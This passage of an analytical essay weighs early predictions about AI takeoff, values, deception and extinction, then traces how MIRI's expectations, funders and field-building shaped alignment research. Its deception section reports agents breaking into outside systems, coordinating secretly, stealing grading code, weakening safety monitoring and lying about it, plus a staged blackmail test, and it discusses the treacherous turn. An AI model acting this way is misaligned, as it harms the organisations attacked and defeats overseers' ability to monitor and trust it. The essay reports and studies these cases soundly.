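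Hanson was also right that AI projects would be able to share improvements. Yudkowsky argued that their designs were so different that an improvement to one would be little use to another. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many forms and then converge, as cars did. AI converged on the transformer, a type of neural network that now handles text, images and speech. An improvement to transformers helps every company that uses them.

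Yudkowsky was more accurate than Hanson about Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a database by hand. Hanson thought it was promising, while Yudkowsky called most of it "bogus". Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before uploaded minds, which Hanson thought slightly less likely. The post rates Hanson as slightly more accurate overall.

Other results are harder to judge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that accumulated human knowledge matters little to a well-designed AI. But language models, which have much broader abilities, learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. Yudkowsky has also claimed that GPT-3, a simple design that could do many things, vindicated what he told Hanson. The post reports that a search of the debate didn't find the argument he remembered. One reader concluded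 that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than forecasting if people still disagree about how it turned out.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how the researcher Paul Christiano later took over Hanson's side of the argument. Around the start of 2022, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. By Bayes' rule, this doubles the odds in favour of the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's higher estimate, but rapid progress in mathematics by several large companies is very different from one AI outgrowing the world in a few weeks.

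The claim about small teams has fared badly. The most capable systems of 2026 come from companies with vast data centres, and those companies remain close rivals. Yudkowsky has attributed the need for so much computing power to the limits of human researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science. He may be right, and a future AI might find algorithms that people missed. But under this defence, no result from human researchers can count against the claim, so only a much more capable AI could test it.

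### AI that improves AI

For decades, Good's idea of machines that design better machines was purely theoretical. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means the model did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude didn't work entirely alone on any kind of task Anthropic measured.

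These figures need some caution because Anthropic used Claude, its own product, to grade Claude. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it was automated.

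Outside measurements also show AI improving quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and so growing about tenfold a year. The best public models reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They did less well when the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

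Critics dispute what a time horizon means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people two minutes and those taking thirty were almost equally hard for AI, so part of the early growth was easier than it looked. The leading models had passed that range by 2025, so this finding casts much less doubt on the recent trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested different assumptions about how long people needed for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

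A more serious objection is that benchmarks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If this comparison is sound, the trend is a poor guide to how much work a company can hand over to AI today, though the real tasks AI can complete could still be getting longer at a similar rate. Naam says this did not happen at OpenAI between June and October.

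METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. In their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, they concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers.

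Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The LessWrong user dprkay replotted the public data and thought it also fitted a single large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with progress about 1.6 times as fast from then on (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026).

If AI really has doubled the pace, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Better models come partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power. If the growth of computing power hasn't changed, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and experiments need computing power too. In a simple model that treats the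 two as equally important,

speed of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so discovering things two to three times as fast without more computing power takes four to nine times the labour. The easiest ideas also run out sooner, which leads Cotra to a rough estimate of ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported twelve, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

None of this establishes an intelligence explosion, which requires each improvement to make the next one come faster. Suppose the first doubling in the quality of AI software takes six months. If each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, the first five take 20 months and progress keeps speeding up. At 125%, they take 49 months and progress keeps slowing down, even though AI is still improving AI.

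In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who wrote the Open Philanthropy report on the long wait for AGI, says he now expects AI to automate its own research much sooner than he did before. He is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed and sees no clear obstacle. Good and Yudkowsky were right that AI would come to do much of the work of improving AI, but so far it has done so over months, inside a large company, with people supervising.

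### Giving machines human values

In a 2007 essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined a device that brings about any outcome its owner specifies. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the owner wishes for her to be far from it. The building explodes and throws her body clear. Adding conditions to the wish doesn't help much, Yudkowsky argued, because what people want depends on countless things they wouldn't think to mention. He concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

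Language models seem to understand much of what people leave unstated in a request. If someone asks one how to get their mother out of a burning house, it will not suggest blowing up the house. In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that this should count against MIRI's earlier position. He said Yudkowsky and his colleagues had treated it as very difficult to produce a function that rates outcomes roughly as a person would, but GPT-4 could already do this about as well as most people, and developers could consult it whenever they liked. He concluded that an important part of the problem had turned out to be easier than MIRI expected.

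Yudkowsky and others replied that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. They thought it would know what its makers meant but might not care, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. On this view, the hard part was always getting an AI to act on human values, and GPT-4's good answers to moral questions are little evidence about whether an AI will do so.

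Barnett had anticipated this reply. He accepted that MIRI expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but argued that people now had a usable description of those values before anyone had built a superintelligence. The order matters because in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom worried that an AI too simple to understand human values couldn't be given them, while one clever enough to understand them might already resist having its goals changed. Language models understood a great deal while they were still weak enough for developers to retrain them.

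The defenders have a better argument, which is that a rating that works for everyday requests could fail when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose a model rates 99.9% of plans correctly. This is excellent for checking one ordinary plan, but a machine that searches a million plans will find about a thousand that the model rates wrongly. If some of those get very high scores, the machine may choose one of them.

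Barnett's argument refutes the claim that nobody could convey human values to a machine without spelling them out. It does not show whether a machine will follow those values when it can get a high score another way.

### Deception and the search for resources

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources. He wrote that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot "will try to break into other machines and make copies of itself", because more computers would help it play better. Bostrom later added the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way.

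Early evidence came from staged tests. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into a fictional firm, where they read emails showing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. Critics objected that the researchers had left the model few other options.

The events of 2026 were harder to dismiss because they affected real organisations. In July, agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation was scored. Later that month, other agents got into OpenAI's own research computers and retrieved private grading code. In October, OpenAI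 described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring, including one that falsely denied doing so.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained access to outside systems without permission. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The rate in the transcripts was far lower, but most of them probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything.

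People who had accepted Omohundro's argument could reasonably feel vindicated. The agents broke into other machines because it would help them with a task, and nobody had given them a desire for power. Sceptics can point out that these were hacking tests, that the usual safeguards were off, and that in Anthropic's four cases Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection. OpenAI thought its October cases might reflect "benign" persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. These are good reasons to doubt that the agents had secret ambitions, but they don't count for much against Omohundro's argument, which doesn't depend on such ambitions.

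The treacherous turn is much harder to test because good behaviour is consistent with both a trustworthy AI and one that is waiting for a chance to misbehave. Suppose a trustworthy AI passes 99% of safety tests and a deceptive one, knowing that it is being watched, passes 98%. The trustworthy AI is then only about 1.01 times as likely to pass a test, so a pass is very weak evidence of trustworthiness. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the related complaint that nobody can easily tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour or just taught it to do well on the tests.

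Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment across most situations. It based this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how the models had been trained, and tests of their behaviour. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published an outside assessment for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

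The review was fairly light, since it drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and the company could have vetoed publication, though it did not remove anything. Safety that depends on models' limited ability will also disappear as they improve. In November METR reviewed another part of the same report (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026) and thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

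### Coherence and single-minded goals

Many early arguments that AI would be dangerous assumed that a very capable AI would behave as if it were maximising one consistent goal. The usual justification was a "coherence argument". Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one they like better. Starting with an apple, they pay to swap it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, and end up with the same fruit and three fewer pennies. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few consistency rules chooses as if maximising the average value of some numerical score, called a utility function. Yudkowsky and Omohundro inferred that a capable AI would avoid wasting resources through inconsistent preferences, and so would come to resemble such a maximiser.

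In December 2018 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that the theorem rules out almost nothing. For example, a robot that just twitches forever is a perfect maximiser of a utility function that gives 1 to every history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. But this robot has no ambitions and no use for extra resources. A utility function is dangerous only if it concerns something like the future state of the world, and the theorem doesn't require that.

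Katja Grace replied in 2021 that coherence arguments still describe a pressure on agents to become more consistent. An agent that already cares somewhat about outcomes, and notices that its inconsistencies leave it worse off, has a reason to remove them. Companies add to the pressure by training agents to get results, because that is what customers pay for. This is a reasonable answer, but it supports a weaker conclusion, about what a capable AI may tend to become rather than what it must be. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley also challenged the argument's first step. An agent can leave some options unranked and still avoid being exploited, as long as it never picks something worse than an option it turned down earlier.

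Evidence from real systems is mixed. Language models often change their answers when someone rewords a question, which a consistent maximiser would not do. But in 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences over outcomes. Agents in 2026 could also pursue an assigned task for many hours, sometimes continuing past obstacles that should have stopped them. Persisting at an assigned task is still a much weaker property than having a single goal behind everything a system does.

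### Extinction

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Engineers, they say, grow an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, without choosing what it ends up wanting. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who invented contraception. They think a superintelligence would probably also end up with strange aims that had little to do with its training, and would use the Earth's resources to pursue them, leaving people no chance to learn from the mistake.

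The philosopher Will MacAskill thought the comparison with evolution was weak, because developers can choose an AI's training data, examine the result and train it again. He also expected progress to be gradual enough for people to learn from weaker systems and get help from them. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that its case depends on a sudden leap in ability that the book does little to defend. Yudkowsky had argued for such a leap in the 2008 debate, and several of his reasons for expecting it turned out to be wrong.

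Yudkowsky and Soares answer that gradual progress wouldn't remove the crucial step. At some point an AI goes from being unable to defeat humanity to being able to, and safety methods tested before then must work the first time afterwards. This seems right, but the size of the step matters. Engineers have more reason to trust a method they have tested on a slightly weaker system than one they have tested only on a much weaker system.

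Nobody has built a system that could test this claim. Even Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the AI of 2026 could kill everyone, so human survival so far is hardly evidence against them. The break-ins are evidence that training can fail to prevent serious misbehaviour, but the developers' critics and most developers already agreed about that.

### How far one success supports the next claim

People who were right about AI when most experts dismissed it often get credit for everything else they said, and they deserve some of it. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be skilled, and right on 80% of such claims, or guessing, and right on 50%. A listener should give the forecaster's first claim a 65% chance of being true. The second claim should get 68% if the first turns out to be true and 59% if it turns out to be false. One result should therefore change the listener's trust in the forecaster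 only slightly.

A claim that comes true can also support another claim by confirming an assumption they share. Suppose extinction requires four things: AI becomes vastly more capable than people, it has harmful aims, nobody corrects them in time, and it can defeat all resistance. If each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of extinction is about 6%. If the first becomes certain, that chance rises to 12.5%. Progress in AI should therefore make a reasonable person more worried, but it doesn't change the other three chances.

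Hanson was right about computing power and shared improvements, and he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe of the kind Yudkowsky fears below 1%. His correct predictions were about how an industry develops. They make a sudden takeover by one basement project less likely, but provide little evidence about what highly capable machines would do if several large companies built them. Yudkowsky's mistake about hardware does not show that AI is safe either. The need for so much hardware may make the danger easier to control, since a government can find a huge data centre more easily than a desktop computer.

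The table separates claims that people often treat as one prediction. The verdicts are judgements as of December 2026.

| Verdict | Claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | AI would do much of the work of improving AI | Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026 |
| Borne out in part | Agents would seek access and resources that nobody gave them | They did so in several tests, mostly hacking exercises |
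| Contradicted so far | A small team with little computing power would build the most capable AI | Large companies with vast data centres did |
| Contradicted | Improvements to one AI would be little use to others | Most developers use similar neural networks |
| Disputed | Machines would be hard to give human values | Models understand these values well but don't always act on them |
| Disputed | Capable agents would deceive people to protect long-term aims | Agents have lied, but nobody has shown a lasting hidden aim |
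| Disputed | A capable AI must act like a maximiser of one goal | The theorems don't require it, though training may encourage it |
| Untested | One AI would leap far ahead within weeks or hours | Progress has sped up, but over months |
| Untested | Superintelligent AI would cause human extinction | Nobody has built one |

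## Documents and funding: how early expectations shaped alignment research

People who believed these claims had to decide what to work on long before anyone could test them. The Singularity Institute left the clearest record of such decisions because it published its plans and changed them several times. Each plan depended on an expectation about how AI would arrive. The plans also influenced alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, long after most alignment researchers worked at other organizations.

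### Racing nanotechnology

On January 1, 2000, months before the institute existed, Yudkowsky (2000) used *The Plan to Singularity* to tell the Extropians list how to bring about the Singularity. Open-source work on AI would start an AI industry, whose progress would lead to a superhuman machine. The target date was 2010 if work began soon. The plan's full text begins with two tools. Aicore was a design for AI programs. Flare, the language that the institute later abandoned, was designed to make programs easy for other programs to read and rewrite.

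Yudkowsky's target date for the Singularity was more a deadline than a forecast. He wrote in this period that he didn't "project" when it would occur, and that with a hundred million dollars a year he would have a reasonable chance of reaching it by 2005. He was in a hurry because of nanotechnology. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival in an early estimate quoted in the EA Forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?* The dates he gave then put nanotechnological war at least five years before a self-improving AI, so the AI would come too late unless somebody sped up its development. He explained that this was why he was "not being picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept".

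This plan depended on his view of AI, so a change in that view could reverse it without any news about nanotechnology. Suppose nanotechnology has a 5% chance of killing everyone each year until a superintelligence arrives, and checking the superintelligence's aims would delay it by three years. The delay adds a 14% chance of extinction (1 − 0.95³). Someone who expects a superintelligence to be kind by default would see no benefit in the delay. But if an unchecked superintelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone and the checks would cut this to 25%, the delay raises the chance of survival from 50% to 64%.

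*Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky's announcement on Foresight's website when the institute became a charity, already listed "Friendly AI" beside seed AI among the subjects the institute was analysing. Friendly AI was at first one component of the machine the institute hoped to build. By his later account, Yudkowsky realised late in 2002 that making an AI friendly was much harder and more dangerous than he had thought. The institute then put that problem first.

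The Singularity Institute still expected to build the AI itself. In December 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that he would like other organisations to try enhancing human intelligence, but that this would take at least a hundred million dollars a year and a way round legal problems with the American drug regulator. A reader later asked whether he had reconsidered AI as the best route after finding friendly AI so difficult. The question was a good one, because he had chosen that route when he thought a superintelligence would be good by default. But money was a constraint, since a tiny charity could afford to write about AI but not to run clinical trials.

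### From recruiting to proofs

For the next several years the institute mostly looked for people and donors. Under Tyler Emerson, its executive director from 2004 to 2009, it started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that ran from 2006 to 2012, according to Timelines. It did this work because it expected that a small, exceptionally able team could solve friendliness and then build the AI, if the institute could find its members. By 2012 it had a community to recruit from but few technical results. It sold the Summit to Singularity University, took the name MIRI, and turned to mathematics.

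The mathematics concerned ideal agents, imaginary reasoners that pursue their goals without mistakes. MIRI expected very capable AI of any design to come to resemble them. Some of the problems also came directly from the idea of a seed AI. In 2013, for example, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote about an AI that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and that must decide whether to build an improved version of itself. The new version would follow the same rule. The first AI could try to reason that its successor's actions will be safe because it will act only on proofs of safety.

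To approve a successor, the AI must trust that whatever the successor proves is true. But a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 shows that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. A system that trusted all its own proofs in this way could therefore prove anything, including that 1 equals 2. The AI can safely approve only a successor with weaker powers of proof than its own, so those powers would decline with each successor.

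This is a real and elegant problem, but it matters most for a machine that redesigns itself and relies on proofs. Neural networks do neither in the way MIRI imagined. Even when AI does much of the work of building the next model, developers train and test that model without proving that it will be safe.

MIRI also defended its theory in a way that didn't depend on predicting how AI would work. *What just happened?* recounts that Nate Soares explained in 2015 that the research looked for things nobody could do "even if the challenge were far simpler". For instance, even with an infinitely fast computer, nobody would know how to write a program that reliably filled the world with diamonds. In 2018 Yudkowsky compared the work to studying how a cannonball could circle the Earth, at a time when people wanted to reach the moon but had no theory of gravity. They would study the cannonball to become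 less confused, without planning to fire it.

According to *What just happened?*, people began to justify research by its direct consequences only as effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, gained influence in the field. MIRI's older justification is respectable for basic science, and Newton's cannonball thought experiment did help people understand orbits. But that justification gives no date by which the research should have become useful, so donors had little way to tell slow progress from no progress.

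As neural networks improved, MIRI changed course. In 2016 it published a second research agenda, on machine learning. In 2017 it began a largely secret programme to find ways of building AI that people could understand better than neural networks, and in late 2020 it said that this programme had mostly failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it expected superintelligence and thought alignment work was very unlikely to succeed before it arrived.

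MIRI's record only partly fits van Lente's idea that requirements outlive the expectations behind them. The institute adopted a machine-learning agenda four years after neural networks won the 2012 image-recognition contest. That isn't especially slow for a group of theorists, given that few experts in those years thought such networks would lead to general intelligence. MIRI's advocacy also followed failed research and rapid progress in AI.

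### Machine-learning researchers choose other problems

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the old worries a much larger and more academic audience in 2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for machine-learning researchers and people from MIRI and similar groups. Many of the researchers took the subject seriously but approached it differently from those groups. They expected powerful AI to grow out of the systems they were already building, so they wanted problems they could study in those systems.

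*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, described five safety problems, using a cleaning robot as its main example. The robot might knock over a vase to finish sooner, or cover its camera so that it sees no mess. Its owner can't check everything it does. It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens, and habits learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) credit the 2016 paper with setting the field's early technical agenda.

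Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, connect the broken vase with Bostrom's imaginary machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips, and the busy owner with the problem of supervising a superintelligence. *Concrete Problems* thus kept several of the old worries but applied them to machines an engineer could build, so a researcher could work on all five problems without believing in the Singularity.

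In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. The robot learned from about 900 of these judgements, without anyone writing down a formula for a good backflip. Companies later used the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn language models into helpful chatbots.

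Safety researchers at company laboratories had access to the best systems, but their employers had other priorities. OpenAI announced its "Superalignment" team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders left. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that when people outside the research team commented on research papers, most of their comments concerned appearances rather than rigour, and that this affected which projects people started. Commercial interests, as well as expectations about AI, had begun to shape the research.

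### How the ideas reached newcomers

Most people who entered the field in these years had never belonged to the Extropians list. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton asked how the field's ideas reached such people. An epistemic culture is a community's way of producing and judging knowledge. In an interview with Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed said the project began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was funding AI safety with money from his cryptocurrency business. The team first looked at who received grants from his FTX Future Fund. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the team then observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions.

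Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed presented the work, lists four places where the culture develops:

1. Career advice and web forums bring people in. The website 80,000 Hours, for instance, ranks causes by importance, neglectedness and how easily more work could help, and lists jobs in the causes it favours.
2. AI forecasts give members a shared sense of how urgent the work is.
3. Safety research circulates on forums, often without peer review, so others can build on it within days.
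4. Prize competitions pay outsiders to work on questions that the community has chosen.

Money could also bring in people who didn't share the funders' beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used FTX money to free themselves from teaching and thought of it as just another grant. Ahmed and colleagues also saw forum users advise one another not to mention a project's connection with effective altruism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* summarises their findings as showing that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation, which created a risk that everyone would come to think alike.

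People in the field have objected to being treated as one community. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described most interviewees as very earnest and said that not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in prioritizing the far future. Some wore the movement's branded clothing but said they just liked the people. A LessWrong reader complained that the study's abstract described the team's work but didn't make its findings clear. The Future Fund's 2022 prize offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change the fund's own forecasts about AI. That is an unusual thing for a closed community to pay for, though the fund's staff set the question.

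The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose editors wanted to publish critical papers that had been hard to publish elsewhere. Jacob Metcalf, one of the editors, told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had criticised some of the papers for being too negative about a community or generalising about people too quickly. The editors saw this as pressure to avoid criticism and had the contributors review one another's work. This may have saved good papers from rejection, but it also meant that people with similar views reviewed them, which is close to what Ahmed and colleagues criticise in AI safety.

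Their account of recruitment is persuasive, but it is much less useful for judging whether the recruits were right, since a correct warning would also need forums, jobs and money. In 2024, Ahmed wondered what people who expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years would say when the time was up. Those deadlines fall between 2027 and 2029, and AI's progress since 2024 has made it harder to call the expectation mere hype.

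Ahmed later said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that roughly a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from the safety field. Readers could mistake their views for a consensus. Philanthropic money also funds some of the journalism on the subject, including Transformer's article on insularity, although that article was quite critical of the community that Transformer's main funder supports.

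### Where the papers and the money went

Records of events, grants and papers give a broader view than interviews. A 2026 database on the genealogy of AI safety sorts 323 events from 2005 to June 2026 by research direction. Work on foundations and strategy, including MIRI's mathematics and Bostrom's philosophy, accounts for six of the nine events up to 2013 (67%) but only 6% of those from 2024 onward, while technical work on actual systems rose to about 60%. The early percentage is imprecise because it is based on so few events.

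The database's most careful count, which includes each paper only once, rose from 351 safety papers in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. Over the same period, papers on learning from human preferences rose from 25 to 1,777, mostly because the method had become a standard part of building language models. Papers on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network, rose from 69 to 657. These counts come from keyword searches, so the trends are more reliable than the exact numbers.

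The database itemises about $764 million in grants, of which interpretability received only about $1 million. Interpretability had 37 times as many papers as one would expect from the usual ratio of papers to grants. It also has funding that doesn't count as grants. Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ interpretability researchers, and the start-up Goodfire raised $50 million from investors. Evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave, received about $97 million in grants, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025 and much of it from governments.

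For years one funder had unusual influence. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, raised its yearly spending on technical safety from $1.2 million in 2015 to $81.7 million in 2021. A survey of safety papers found that 120 credited it in their acknowledgements, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder. But the share of papers that the survey linked to an established safety organisation or funder fell from 56% in 2019 (five of nine) to 16% in 2026 (150 of 954). Most of the field's recent growth has come from people with no obvious tie to the organisations that started it.

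### Safety and ethics

Meanwhile, other researchers were studying harm that AI systems already caused, such as discrimination in hiring or wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition. They usually called their subject AI ethics. If early expectations narrowed AI safety, one would expect few connections between the two groups.

Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched for 114 terms typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics, and used a language model to remove irrelevant results. This left 6,442 papers, of which 45% used only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and 9% both. They then built a network of co-authors and found that in 83% of collaborations, both authors belonged to the same side. Just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links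 between the sides. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one side rose to 91%.

The division is real, but its size is hard to interpret. Specialists in any two subjects mostly work with others in their own subject, and the study doesn't compare safety and ethics with other pairs of neighbouring fields. By the same keyword test, 51% of authors with at least two papers had written on both subjects, so the 83% probably applies more to specialists than to the whole field. The study also leaves out forum posts and unreviewed papers, which contain much of the work that grew out of the old mailing lists.

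A map of co-authors cannot show what caused the division between AI safety and AI ethics. The safety side may be narrow because of its history, and the ethics side had its own reasons to keep away. Some ethics researchers argue that talk of extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI harms now, while some engineers find calls for "justice" too vague to build into a system. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that critics have blamed safety's ties to effective altruism and the rationalist community for excluding people with other views, and that the field has since expanded into governance and the safety of whole organisations and systems.

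Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that people in the field often reserve the term "AI safety" for preventing catastrophes caused by future systems, and treat work on privacy and biased algorithms as marginal. Yet most researchers would probably agree that AI safety means preventing harm from AI, which clearly includes that work. The narrower use affects who gets hired, funded and invited to advise governments. A funder could still reasonably decide that preventing extinction matters more, but should defend that as a judgement about priorities rather than settle it by definition.

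### Why theory came first

The most obvious explanation for the early emphasis on theory is that people inherited expectations about a self-rewriting seed AI and chose problems to match. It is also plausible that there were no systems worth experimenting on, or that a few donors preferred theory. The table shows what each explanation implies and which records could test it.

| Explanation | What should have happened if it is right | Records that could test it |
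|---|---|---|
| Inherited expectations | People from the old community chose different problems from outsiders who had the same tools | Early research proposals by both groups, including rejected ideas |
| No suitable systems | Both groups worked on theory, then turned to experiments as AI improved | Dates when each researcher first had access to capable systems |
| Funders' tastes | Researchers changed topics when their funders changed | Applications that funders refused, and what the applicants did next |

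The lack of AI systems to study explains much of why early alignment research included few experiments. In 2005 nobody could ask a language model to explain its reasoning or watch an AI agent break into a computer. The field turned heavily to experiments when such systems appeared, which fits this explanation.

But some useful experiments were possible much earlier. In 1998 the Danish researchers Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist by rewarding it for riding towards a goal. They hadn't penalised it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. This is the same kind of failure as the cleaning robot that covers its camera. In 2017 DeepMind published a set of safety tests in which a simple agent moves around a small grid, for example trying to reach a square without pushing a box into a corner. A computer from the 1990s could have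 run puzzles like these. The Singularity Institute could have tried something similar. Part of the reason it didn't is that it expected the real danger to come from a mind that could redesign itself, which would have made a clumsy program on a grid seem irrelevant.

The work of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supports the same reading. Like MIRI, he and his students worked on theory and had no advanced systems to examine. But they studied how a machine could learn what a person wants by watching and cooperating with that person, and they didn't make a self-rewriting machine's trust in its own proofs a central problem. Russell's example alone can't firmly support my reading, because he differed from MIRI's staff in training and institution as well as expectations.

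Funders' tastes are the weakest explanation for how the emphasis on abstract theory began. There was hardly any grant money in the early years, although private donors such as Thiel kept MIRI going. When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it stated strong reservations about the research, based partly on the opinions of outside experts. The following year it gave OpenAI $30 million. A funder that preferred abstract theory is unlikely to have divided its money this way. Funders may have mattered more later, when there was enough money to attract people to particular topics.

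The explanations also overlap, because Thiel and other early donors may have paid for theory because they shared the institute's expectations. In that case, the money wasn't a separate cause. Sudden changes in funding that had nothing to do with research could help separate the explanations. The FTX Future Fund had promised about $160 million and paid AI safety projects at least $18.7 million by the time Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in November 2022. If money determined what people studied, topics that depended on FTX should have lost researchers faster than similar topics that didn't. If the researchers found other funders and continued the same work, their expectations or the available systems probably mattered more. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

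The evidence so far suggests that the field began with theory in large part because it lacked capable systems to study, but that inherited expectations explain MIRI's choice of theory better than this lack does.

### Lost years and useful preparation

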